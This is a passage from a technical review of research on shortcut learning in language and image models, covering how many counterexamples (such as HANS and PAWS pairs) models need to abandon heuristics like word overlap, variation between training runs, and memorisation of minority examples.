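They tried ten amounts of each kind, from none to 100,000, in every combination. With four valid features and about three runs per combination, they trained 1,191 models, all small networks without pretraining. The test sequences used numbers that never appeared in training, so a model could not succeed by memorising particular repeated numbers.

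The test set had 10,000 sequences in each of four groups. The table shows how three possible rules would perform on them:

| Test group | Correct label | Answer 1 only if there is a 2 | Always answer 1 | Use the valid feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| Shortcut only | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Valid feature only | 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Neither feature | 0 | Right | Wrong | Right |

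Without counterexamples, the models behaved as if they followed the first rule. As Jha and colleagues added valid-only examples, up to about 2,000 (1% of the training set), accuracy rose on the valid-only group and on sequences with both features, but stayed flat or fell on the other two groups. We would expect this if the models were moving towards always answering 1. They had learned that a sequence without a 2 can still have the label 1, but not how to tell which ones do. Accuracy rose in all four groups only with more valid-only examples than this. No rule based on the shortcut alone can raise accuracy in all four.

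Testing only the valid-only group would have made the early change look like progress. Jha and colleagues therefore compared it with the neither-feature group. The shortcut, a 2, is absent from both groups, so a model that looks only for a 2 must answer 1 equally often in both. The difference between the groups did not grow with few counterexamples, and grew only once the models had begun to use the valid feature.

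The same check works on HANS, where every pair has full word overlap. When McCoy and colleagues withheld clauses after "unless" and "because", BERT scored perfectly on the counterexamples, but the difference between the shares of valid and invalid inferences it accepted shrank from 50 points to 3. After training on 1,215 inversions, the difference on the overlap examples instead grew from 24 points to 50.

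Shortcut-only counterexamples produced a similar two-stage pattern, with more variation. For the two hardest features, even large numbers of these examples did not produce high accuracy on the valid-only group, although the models reached perfect accuracy on the other three groups. The models seem to have used the valid feature when a 2 was present and kept answering 0 when there was no 2. For the hardest feature, if the training set had at most ten valid-only examples, adding shortcut-only examples never improved accuracy on the valid-only group.

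Researchers who augment real datasets mostly add shortcut-only examples, because templates make them easy to produce. But MNLI is a better starting point than the artificial base set, because it already has many entailed pairs without full word overlap.

A poor score after training with few counterexamples is weak evidence of a model limitation, because the same type of network often learned the valid feature when given more. The 1% figure may not apply to other settings. Jha and colleagues kept the base set at one size, so they could not tell whether the number of counterexamples or their share of the training set matters.

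### Predicting the dose from extractability

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, investigated whether extractability predicts how many counterexamples a pretrained model needs. They compared the description length of the shortcut, *s*, with that of the valid or target feature, *t*:

relative extractability = MDL(s) ÷ MDL(t)

MDL stands for minimum description length. A higher ratio means the valid feature is easier to extract relative to the shortcut. If the shortcut were the easy feature in the 800-example case and the valid feature were the hard one, the ratio would be 124 ÷ 408, or about 0.3.

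The models had to decide whether sentences were grammatical. The valid features came from three areas of English grammar:

- subject-verb agreement
- the contexts that allow words like "ever"
- the contexts where a verb can lack its usual object, as in "I know what you recognized"

Lovering and colleagues combined these with shortcuts such as sentence length, tense or the presence of certain words to make 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the shortcut is a singular noun just before the verb, as in the grammatical sentence "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman." The counterexample replaces "wound" with "wounds", which agrees with "lawyer" instead of "teachers".

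For each pair, they started with 2,000 sentences that had both features or neither. They then introduced shortcut-only counterexamples at rates of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, with three runs at each rate. The required dose was the lowest rate at which the model's F-score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false detections, exceeded 0.99. The table gives the rank correlation between relative extractability and required dose. A value of −1 would mean that an easier valid feature always went with a smaller dose:

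| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe word representations | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The difficulty of extracting the valid feature matters relative to that of the shortcut. The description length of the valid feature alone had a correlation of only 0.44 with the dose BERT needed. (The correlation is positive because a longer description means a harder feature.) When the valid feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models often used it without any counterexamples. A feature that BERT can detect almost perfectly in isolation may still need a large dose if the shortcut is as easy to detect as word overlap.

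Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. Their measurement also overlaps with the outcome they predicted. To estimate MDL(t), they trained the whole model to separate sentences with only the shortcut from sentences with both features. The counterexamples require the model to learn the same distinction, so a feature with a long description should need more of them. The estimate is still useful for planning, but it doesn't independently explain why the model uses one feature rather than the other.

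Experiments on images give better causal evidence. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. Enlarging the circle made the model rely more on its colour. The colour was easier to detect but no more reliable than before, so the size must have caused the change. If the circle was large enough, the model preferred its colour to the square's even when the square's predicted the label more reliably. The researchers did not measure how this affects the number of counterexamples a model needs.

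### More pretraining lowers the required dose

If pretraining makes valid features easier to extract, a model with more pretraining should need fewer counterexamples. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this by pretraining twelve RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public base version of RoBERTa, whose pretraining text they estimated at 30 billion words.

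Warstadt and colleagues built 20 classification tasks that each paired a grammatical feature with a superficial one. In one task, every training sentence with the label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained "the", while sentences with the label 0 had neither property. Each test sentence had one property without the other, and the test sentences used different templates from the training sentences. They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples. They call this inoculation, but the counterexamples were in the training set from the start, as in augmentation.

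| Words of pretraining text | Dose at which the grammatical feature begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The change is never complete, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

Individual tasks varied widely around these overall patterns. When the grammatical feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the superficial one was capitalisation, the public RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 sentences. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

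Control tasks help explain the difference. Warstadt and colleagues also trained every model on each feature alone, with no competing feature. Most models learned most features almost perfectly, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words struggled with two of the four grammatical features. They left a model out of the main comparison wherever it had failed the relevant control. The remaining models could represent the grammatical feature, but those with little pretraining still preferred the superficial one. A model that already represents the right feature can therefore still need many counterexamples if it strongly prefers another.

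The models differed in more than the amount of pretraining text. Warstadt and colleagues also considered smaller models for the smaller pretraining sets, to avoid overfitting, and the public RoBERTa was pretrained on additional kinds of text. These factors may account for some of the difference in dose.

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on what the model can do before training. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, they studied physics problems where a familiar formula stops being valid, for instance because a particle is too small. The heuristic is to use the formula anyway. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but it rarely learned types of problem it had never solved before training.

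They then took 17 problem types that the model had seldom solved and still failed after reinforcement learning. In each of two runs, they randomly assigned every type 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples to train on before reinforcement learning. The model learned 16 of the 26 cases with examples and none of the 8 without. A single example raised average accuracy to only 3%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 55%. Because the number of examples was assigned randomly, differences in difficulty between the types are unlikely to explain the result. A replication with Ministral 3 8B found an effect in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive. The test problems used the same templates with different numbers, so the model may not have learned to apply the new formulas more widely.

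### Why the preferred rule depends on the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an explanation for why a model would prefer a shortcut at one dose and the valid rule at another. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections it requires:

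total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label, given the rule

N is the number of training examples. A shortcut is cheap to describe, but it makes mistakes that cost extra bits on every new batch of data. A more accurate rule is expensive to describe but cheaper per example. The accurate rule becomes the better choice when N exceeds:

(extra bits to describe the accurate rule) ÷ (bits it saves per example)

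If the accurate rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves 0.4 bits per example, a learner that minimises the total number of bits would switch to it at 5,000 examples. Counterexamples lower this number because the shortcut needs more bits to encode them. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could lower it too, by shortening the description of the accurate rule. That would fit the RoBERTa results.

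They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's shape was the valid feature and its colour was an unreliable shortcut. They estimated the description length of each rule by prequential coding, predicted the amount of data at which networks would switch features, and compared it with the amount at which trained networks did switch. Across the settings they tried, the predicted and observed amounts had a correlation of 0.976.

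More data did not always help. In another version, each image also contained one of many small patterns that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did in training but were unreliable elsewhere. The networks relied on the shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with more data they learned the patterns and relied on those instead. Enlarging an ordinary training set can therefore introduce a new shortcut as well as remove an old one.

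The theory also bears on whether the number or the share of counterexamples matters. Suppose the valid rule is always right and costs 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, which is right except on the counterexamples. The formula then gives these switching points:

| Share of counterexamples | Training examples at the switch | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88,000 | 88 |
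| 1% | 12,400 | 124 |
| 10% | 2,130 | 213 |

The share of counterexamples varies by a factor of 100, but their number varies by less than a factor of three. For an ideal learner of this kind, the number matters much more than the share. Real networks also respond to dilution, as in Thorne and Vlachos's comparison of mixed and sequential training. The theory describes the rule a learner should end up with, but ordinary training may stop before reaching it. Marty and colleagues tested only image networks without pretraining, and these moved between features gradually rather than in a single jump.

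### Variation between training runs

Two training runs with the same data can produce very different scores on a challenge set. The 100 BERT models in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* had the same pretrained weights and the same MNLI training data. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer that chooses the label. On MNLI they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS counterexamples they varied much more:

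| HANS counterexamples | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| All lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| All subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| All constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

With one run per condition, a researcher could see the swap score rise from 0% to 66% by chance, without adding any counterexamples, and MNLI accuracy would not reveal this. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end at many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this, reporting that the runs that did well on overlap examples and those that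 did badly lie in separate regions of possible weights. An average over both kinds of run may not match any actual model, so it helps to report every run's score.

A margin of error based on the number of test questions does not capture this variation between training runs. HANS has 1,000 subject/object swaps, so for a model that scores 19%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.2 points, while the standard deviation between runs is 17 points. The problem also appears outside BERT and HANS. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model repeatedly, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

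The number of runs needed depends on this variation and on the size of the effect. A standard approximation for comparing two averages is:

runs per condition ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that scores vary equally in both conditions and roughly follow a bell curve, so it is only a guide, especially when the answer is a handful of runs. For the HANS examples it gives:

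| HANS counterexamples | Runs to detect 10 points | Runs to detect 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Subject/object swap | 46 | 12 |
| Prepositional phrases | 51 | 13 |
| All lexical overlap | 23 | 6 |

Five runs are enough to establish a rise from 19% to 100%, but not to rank two augmentation methods that differ by 10 points. The weights of all 100 BERT models are public, so a researcher can use them as the baseline and train new models only for the augmented condition. With such a large baseline, the researcher needs about half as many new runs.

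Repeating only the fine-tuning may still understate the variation, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Most runs developed in very similar ways, but a few were outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions became more alike across runs again late in pretraining, while the smallest models' predictions never did. A conclusion about a type of model, rather than one set of pretrained weights, is safer if it holds for more than one pretraining run.

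### Planning the experiment

A design that takes these results into account has six parts:

1. Train the model on the valid feature alone, without a competing shortcut. If it cannot learn the feature even then, adding counterexamples to the full dataset is unlikely to help.
2. Test a range of doses, starting at zero and roughly tripling each time, for example 0, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. Report both the number of counterexamples and their share of the training set. If a score is still rising at the largest dose, the range is too short to support a verdict of model limitation.
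3. At every dose, measure accuracy where the shortcut is right as well as where it is wrong.
4. Run several seeds at every dose, using the variation at zero to decide how many. Draw more than one set of counterexamples as well.
5. Include a matched control that gets the same amount of extra training without the evidence against the shortcut.
6. Repeat the dose curve with a model that has no pretraining.

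The control in step 5 can considerably change the estimated effect of the counterexamples. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, trained an image classifier to associate a small marker with cars. They then trained it further on 50 images, half of them cars without the marker and half other objects with it. The share of predictions that changed when they added the marker to a test image fell by 23 percentage points, but it also fell by 9 points in a control that used the same images without any markers. More than a third of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the counterexamples.

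Training a model without pretraining on the same counterexamples shows how much of the required knowledge they can teach. Suppose a pretrained model learns to separate valid from invalid inferences after 100 counterexamples, and the same architecture with random starting weights needs 10,000. The pretrained model probably had most of what it needed, and its original failure was a gap in the training data. If both need about 10,000, the counterexamples are probably teaching the feature from scratch. The model without pretraining will usually do worse on the original task too, so the number of counterexamples at which each model starts to improve is a more useful comparison than their final scores. The models that Warstadt and colleagues pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words are public and can be used to test intermediate amounts of pretraining.

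## Rare counterexamples already in the training data

A dose curve starts where the researcher has added no counterexamples, but the model may have already seen some in training. MNLI, for example, contains several hundred minority examples, which are sentence pairs that break the overlap rule. If a training set has no such pairs, the model's failure may be an ordinary data gap. If it has hundreds, the model may have learned the pattern slowly, memorised the individual pairs or largely ignored them. A researcher who adds data without first checking for existing counterexamples cannot tell these cases apart and does not know how much the dose changed.

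### Counting the counterexamples

For the overlap heuristic, the count starts from every pair whose label is neutral or contradiction and computes:

overlap = hypothesis words that also occur in the premise ÷ all hypothesis words

A pair with an overlap of 100% is a full counterexample. The subsequence and constituent heuristics need stricter versions of this count. McCoy and colleagues counted all three in the MNLI training set:

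| Heuristic | Pairs where it gives the right answer | Pairs where it gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. Even the count of 261 overstates the evidence against the overlap rule, because 133 of those pairs have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a dropped negation means contradiction, while keeping the overlap rule for everything else. The other 128 pairs are stronger evidence against the rule. One has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

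Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727 full counterexamples in the same training set, nearly three times as many. The reason for the difference is uncertain because McCoy and colleagues do not state their exact rule. Their published examples count as full overlap only if the program ignores capital letters and separates punctuation from words, so those two choices probably don't explain the difference. The treatment of contractions is a more likely cause. A program finds full overlap between "I don't care" and "I do care" if it splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", but not if it keeps "don't" whole. Splitting would mostly add contradictions that involve negation, which are the least informative kind.

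The choice of count affects how one reads later experiments. If MNLI has 727 counterexamples, the 405 inversions that Min and colleagues added increased the total by a factor of about 1.6 rather than 2.5. A published count should therefore include the counting rule and, ideally, the list of examples.

### What pretrained models learn from them

Tu and colleagues asked whether these few hundred pairs explain why pretrained models do better on HANS. They also studied Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a task with a similar shortcut. The model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Pairs with the same words usually do, such as "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?". Among about 364,000 training pairs, Tu and colleagues found only 247 with identical words and different meanings.

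The matching challenge set, PAWS, consists of pairs with high word overlap, many of which differ in meaning. One pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". The version built from QQP questions has 677 test pairs.

The researchers trained each model for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training set) and averaged five runs:

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
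|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random starting weights | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

The HANS scores cover both labels, so a model that always follows the overlap rule scores 50%. If BERT base accepted every valid inference, its score of 62.5% would mean it rejected only a quarter of the invalid ones. The same calculation gives just over half for RoBERTa large.

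To test whether the minority examples caused the gains, Tu and colleagues sorted the neutral and contradiction pairs in MNLI by overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. As a control, they removed the same number of pairs at random. Random removal did not change HANS accuracy, while removing the high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. With 6.4% of the training data removed this way, most pretrained models scored near chance, as badly as models without pretraining. RoBERTa large did slightly better than the rest.

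This is strong evidence that pretraining alone does not teach a model to avoid the overlap rule. The model also needs examples in the task data that contradict the rule, and pretraining helps it learn more from them. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, more than thirty times the 727 with full overlap. The models probably also learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap, which a count of full counterexamples leaves out.

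Unlike the random control, the targeted removal takes out only neutral and contradiction pairs, which raises the share of entailed pairs in the training set from about 33% to 36%. That shift seems too small to explain a fall to chance, though removing low-overlap pairs with the same labels would have ruled out this explanation. A more serious ambiguity is that targeted removal both takes away examples that could teach the right rule and makes overlap a more reliable sign of entailment in the remaining data. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

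The results within HANS also fit the number of counterexamples in the training data. About 85% of the 727 pairs break only the broad lexical overlap heuristic, which leaves roughly 110 for the subsequence and constituent heuristics together. BERT base scored 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, but 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. A single HANS score can therefore average results for one heuristic with few training counterexamples and two with even fewer.

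### Why PAWS hardly improves

Pretraining brought no comparable gain on PAWS. BERT base scored lower than the same network without pretraining, and RoBERTa base scored only 2 points higher. One reason could be that QQP has fewer counterexamples than MNLI, and Tu and colleagues suspected that the PAWS pattern is also harder to learn.

They tested this by fine-tuning the pretrained models on up to 11,990 examples from either PAWS or HANS. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach about 90% even with the full set. If thousands of examples devoted to the pattern are barely enough, 247 examples among 364,000 ordinary pairs are very unlikely to be enough.

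PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2, with parse trees 11.4 levels high against 7.5. Accuracy on PAWS fell as sentence length or tree height increased. HANS is also easy because it was generated from thirty templates, so a model can learn its patterns from a few examples of each. The rapid recovery on HANS therefore gives a poor estimate of how many examples a naturally varied pattern needs.

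The two learning curves show that the same number of fine-tuning examples does not suit every challenge set. Someone who fine-tuned on a few hundred examples of each would see performance recover fully on HANS but only weakly on PAWS, and might conclude that the models cannot learn the PAWS pattern. The full PAWS curve supports a different explanation, at least for most of the examples: the training data has a gap that takes many more examples to fill.

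### Rare examples take longer to learn

Three or four epochs of ordinary fine-tuning are enough for the original tests, MNLI and QQP, where accuracy levelled off after about three. But accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. The longer fine-tuning explains much of the difference between BERT base's 62.5% on HANS here and the 53.8% that Tu and colleagues cite from earlier work.

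They also tracked the MNLI pairs with at least 80% overlap whose label is not entailment. The average loss on the whole training set (the error that training is meant to reduce) fell quickly, but the loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to get near zero. On held-out pairs of the same kind, accuracy levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all held-out pairs. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) describes the same delay, in which ordinary training reaches high accuracy on MNLI's minority examples only towards the end.

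A simple experiment shows how rarity alone can cause such a delay. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, trained small networks on inputs with a shortcut and a valid feature that could take 500 values. A two-layer network needed 772 training steps on average to reach perfect accuracy when the shortcut was wrong on 25% of inputs, and 1,953 when it was wrong on only 4%. Before reaching perfect accuracy, the network tended to get stuck at the accuracy it could achieve using only the shortcut.

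Chiang then pretrained the first layer to predict the shortcut from the valid feature, much as BERT predicts a hidden word from its context. This cut the number of steps from 1,953 to 857, but made no difference when the shortcut was right only half the time and so carried no information. The networks were linear and the inputs artificial, so the experiment explains at most part of what happens in BERT.

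The delay matters for inoculation because Liu and colleagues' stopping rule can end training while a model is still learning the rare pattern. Before attributing a failure to the data or the model, it is worth training longer and plotting accuracy on held-out minority examples after every epoch.

### Adding other tasks

Tu and colleagues also tried multi-task learning to help the models learn more from the counterexamples already in their training data. One model trains on several datasets at once, sharing everything except the final layer for each task. They added MNLI, SNLI and HANS to the training for QQP, and SNLI, QQP and PAWS to the training for MNLI. No model trained on the challenge set for its own task.

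| Model and target task | Challenge set | Target task alone | With other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, MNLI | HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| RoBERTa base, MNLI | HANS | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT base, QQP | PAWS | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa base, QQP | PAWS | 42.6% | 51.7% |

Accuracy on the original tests changed by one point or less. RoBERTa's change on HANS was not statistically significant, perhaps because RoBERTa already learns most of what it can from the MNLI counterexamples.

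The PAWS gain might have come from the HANS examples in the mixture, which also penalise reliance on word overlap. But leaving HANS out lowered BERT's PAWS score by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. Tu and colleagues then removed minority examples from one dataset at a time, with random removals of the same size as controls:

| Removed from BERT's mixture | PAWS score |
|---|---|
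| Nothing | 45.9% |
| 228 random QQP pairs | 44.3% |
| 228 QQP counterexamples | 38.2% |
| 727 random MNLI pairs | 45.0% |
| 727 MNLI counterexamples | 44.3% |

Removing 228 QQP pairs, about 0.06% of that training set, eliminated most of the ten-point gain. Training on the other tasks evidently made BERT better at learning from the rare QQP examples and did little without them. About 250 examples can therefore be too few for good performance and still matter a great deal. This removal is also more precise than the one on MNLI, which took out thousands of pairs.

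### Finding minority examples without knowing the heuristic

Researchers can count word overlap only if they already suspect it matters. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) instead find minority examples by checking after each epoch whether the model labels each training example correctly. An example is forgettable if the model gets it right and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right.

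They mostly used weak models for this step, because a weak model memorises less and has to rely on simple cues. The simplest averages the word representations of each sentence and ignores word order. After five epochs on MNLI, it had 63,390 forgettable examples, about 16% of the training set, compared with 17,748 for BERT.

The forgettable set contains many counterexamples to known shortcuts. In MNLI as a whole, word overlap, on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (all words shared), averages 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for other pairs. In the weak model's forgettable set, entailed pairs have less overlap than the others, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.30. Negation words such as "not" and "never" appear in 31.5% of contradictory hypotheses and 10.4% of other hypotheses across MNLI, but in the forgettable set they appear in 9.9% of contradictory hypotheses and 11.5% of the others.

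The researchers fine-tuned BERT on the full training set for three epochs, then on the forgettable examples alone for three more with a smaller learning rate:

| Second round of training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| 63,390 random examples | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| The weak model's 63,390 forgettable examples | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| BERT's own 17,748 forgettable examples | 83.0% | 68.9% |

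The same procedure raised BERT's PAWS score from 34.5% to 48.8%, while accuracy on QQP fell from 90.9% to 89.0%. The HANS score of XLNet large, a bigger pretrained model, rose from 76.1% to 83.1%.

The second round works like inoculation but uses no new data. If performance recovers, the training set already held useful examples, but ordinary training gave them too little influence. Collecting more data could then help, but training longer or giving some examples more weight may be cheaper.

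Part of the recovery may be a change in BERT's threshold for answering "entailment". Before BERT trained on the forgettable examples a second time, it already gave valid HANS inferences a higher probability of entailment than invalid ones, but both probabilities were high, and only a threshold far above 50% separated them. Afterwards, the best threshold was 50%. So BERT had some of the required knowledge before the second round, which agrees with the other evidence that it has syntactic knowledge it does not use.

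Some forgettable examples may not be counterexamples. A model may never learn an example because its label is wrong, and QQP is known to have noisy labels. Forgettable examples also help only after the model has learned the task from ordinary data. When BERT was trained from the start on only its own forgettable examples, it scored 49.6% on MNLI, compared with 74.7% for a random set of the same size, and only 37.9% on HANS.

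The results also depend on which weak model is used to find the examples. The second round of fine-tuning on the word-averaging model's examples brought no improvement on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, or on a version of the MNLI test set that leaves out examples a model can solve from the hypothesis alone. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used a weak model that saw only the hypothesis, accuracy on this MNLI set rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. It therefore still helps to have some idea of the suspected shortcut when choosing the weak model.

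### When a model memorises its counterexamples

A model can also fit every minority example in training and learn nothing general from them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, showed this with two image datasets. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and the dataset has few blond men. In Waterbirds the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. The researchers weighted the training examples so that every group counted equally, then varied the size of the model:

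| Dataset and model | Error on the worst group in training | Error on the worst group in the test |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest model | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large models | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, best small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test accuracy improved with size, which concealed the problem. Sagawa and colleagues explain the problem by how much memorisation each solution requires. A large model can reach zero training error either by using the valid feature and memorising the examples where that feature is unclear, or by using the shortcut and memorising only the minority examples. When the minority examples are few and the shortcut is easy to read, the second solution needs less memorisation, and training tends to find it.

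In a simulation with 3,000 examples, 90% of which fit the shortcut, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, while the best small model had 28.5%. When the groups were the same size, large models did better than all the small ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore recommend discarding majority examples, which raises the share of counterexamples without changing their number. A large model trained this way on under 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it. The share was decisive for these models, although the number matters much more for an ideal learner that minimises description length.

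Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the cause in a model with three kinds of input:

x = (valid feature, shortcut, noise unique to this example)

The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and is easier to learn than the valid feature. Without the noise, a model first learns the shortcut, then has to shift to the valid feature to get right the minority of examples where the shortcut fails. The noise lets the model recognise each of these examples separately, so its training error reaches zero without any pressure to learn the valid feature. Bayat and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with enough noise dimensions and a shortcut it can learn quickly enough, predictions on new examples follow the shortcut with a probability approaching 1.

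They measure memorisation by retraining without an example, or by estimating the result:

memorisation = P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

On Waterbirds, minority examples had higher scores than majority ones. Bayat and colleagues then changed training to emphasize examples that a second model, not trained on them, would get wrong. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group in MNLI from 67.9% to 74.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.4%. As with forgettable examples, the gain required no new data.

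Memorised examples may depend on only a small part of the network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes switching off up to three channels (groups of weights that detect one pattern) in an image model trained on Waterbirds. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points on minority groups but by no more than about 2 on majority groups. But the model had learned only 48% and 70% of the training examples in the two minority groups beforehand, and uncertain predictions are easier to upset. The difference between training and test accuracy is more direct evidence of memorisation. It was over 12 points for each minority group and less than 1.5 for each majority group.

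These results seem to conflict with those of Tu and colleagues, where larger models did better on HANS. BERT large scored 9 points higher than BERT base, although both were pretrained on the same text. BERT's accuracy on held-out minority pairs also rose during training and did not later fall, so it had not just memorised the training pairs. Pretraining may explain the difference by making the valid feature easier to extract, but Tu and colleagues leave open why their models don't overfit to the minority examples.

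For a particular model, the question can be settled by setting aside some of the minority examples before training and comparing three scores:

- Low accuracy on the minority examples used in training means that the model has not yet fitted them. It may need more epochs, or the examples may need more weight.
- High accuracy on those examples but low accuracy on the ones set aside suggests memorisation. More varied counterexamples or fewer majority examples may help.
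- High accuracy on both but low accuracy on the challenge set suggests that the challenge set contains patterns the training set lacks.

### Removal and corruption studies from 2026

Recent studies test what language models learn from their pretraining text by removing parts of it, which is more informative than counting direct examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a given prediction, to find sentences that help a model learn any of 15 grammatical phenomena without being direct examples of it. Removing this indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing a matched random group of sentences in all 75 pairs of models. A search that finds no direct examples of a pattern therefore doesn't show that the training data lack relevant evidence.

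*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) adds a test where the cause of the failure is known in advance, because the researchers created the data gap themselves. They left all the text in place but stopped the model from training on the predictions that belong to one skill, then later restored those predictions. The model learned much of the skill from the rest of the data, and once the predictions were restored, it needed only a small fraction of the examples that an untrained model needs. In inoculation, quick recovery like this is the sign of a data gap.

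The number of direct examples of a rule in the training data does not by itself determine whether a model knows the rule. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a language model with 11.5 million parameters learned a rare rule during pretraining and could lose it before pretraining ended. The researchers could make it lose the rule by changing the statistics of the surrounding text while keeping every example of the rule. The model and its synthetic training text are very small, so the effect may be weaker in large models.

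Corrupting the data instead of removing examples suggests that the original test requires little of the information in a sentence. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) trained RoBERTa base on MNLI with every noun deleted, and the model still scored 85.8% on the intact test. Tu and colleagues got 87.4% from the same type of model with ordinary training, though the two setups may differ. Sentences without nouns can hardly teach a model who did what to whom, yet the MNLI score was only slightly lower. OLMo 3 32B, a much larger model that received no MNLI examples, kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy when the researchers deleted the nouns from the test sentences.

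In large fine-tuning sets, a language model can search for content that counting words would miss. In *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) present GoalCover, which divides a goal into specific abilities and has a version of GPT-4 score how well each training example supports each ability, from 0 to 1. To test it, they removed examples containing keywords such as "cardiac" or "medicare" from medical, legal and programming datasets. They report that the average score fell by 25.6% for the targeted abilities and 2.1% for the others, although the six targeted results they list average about 32%.

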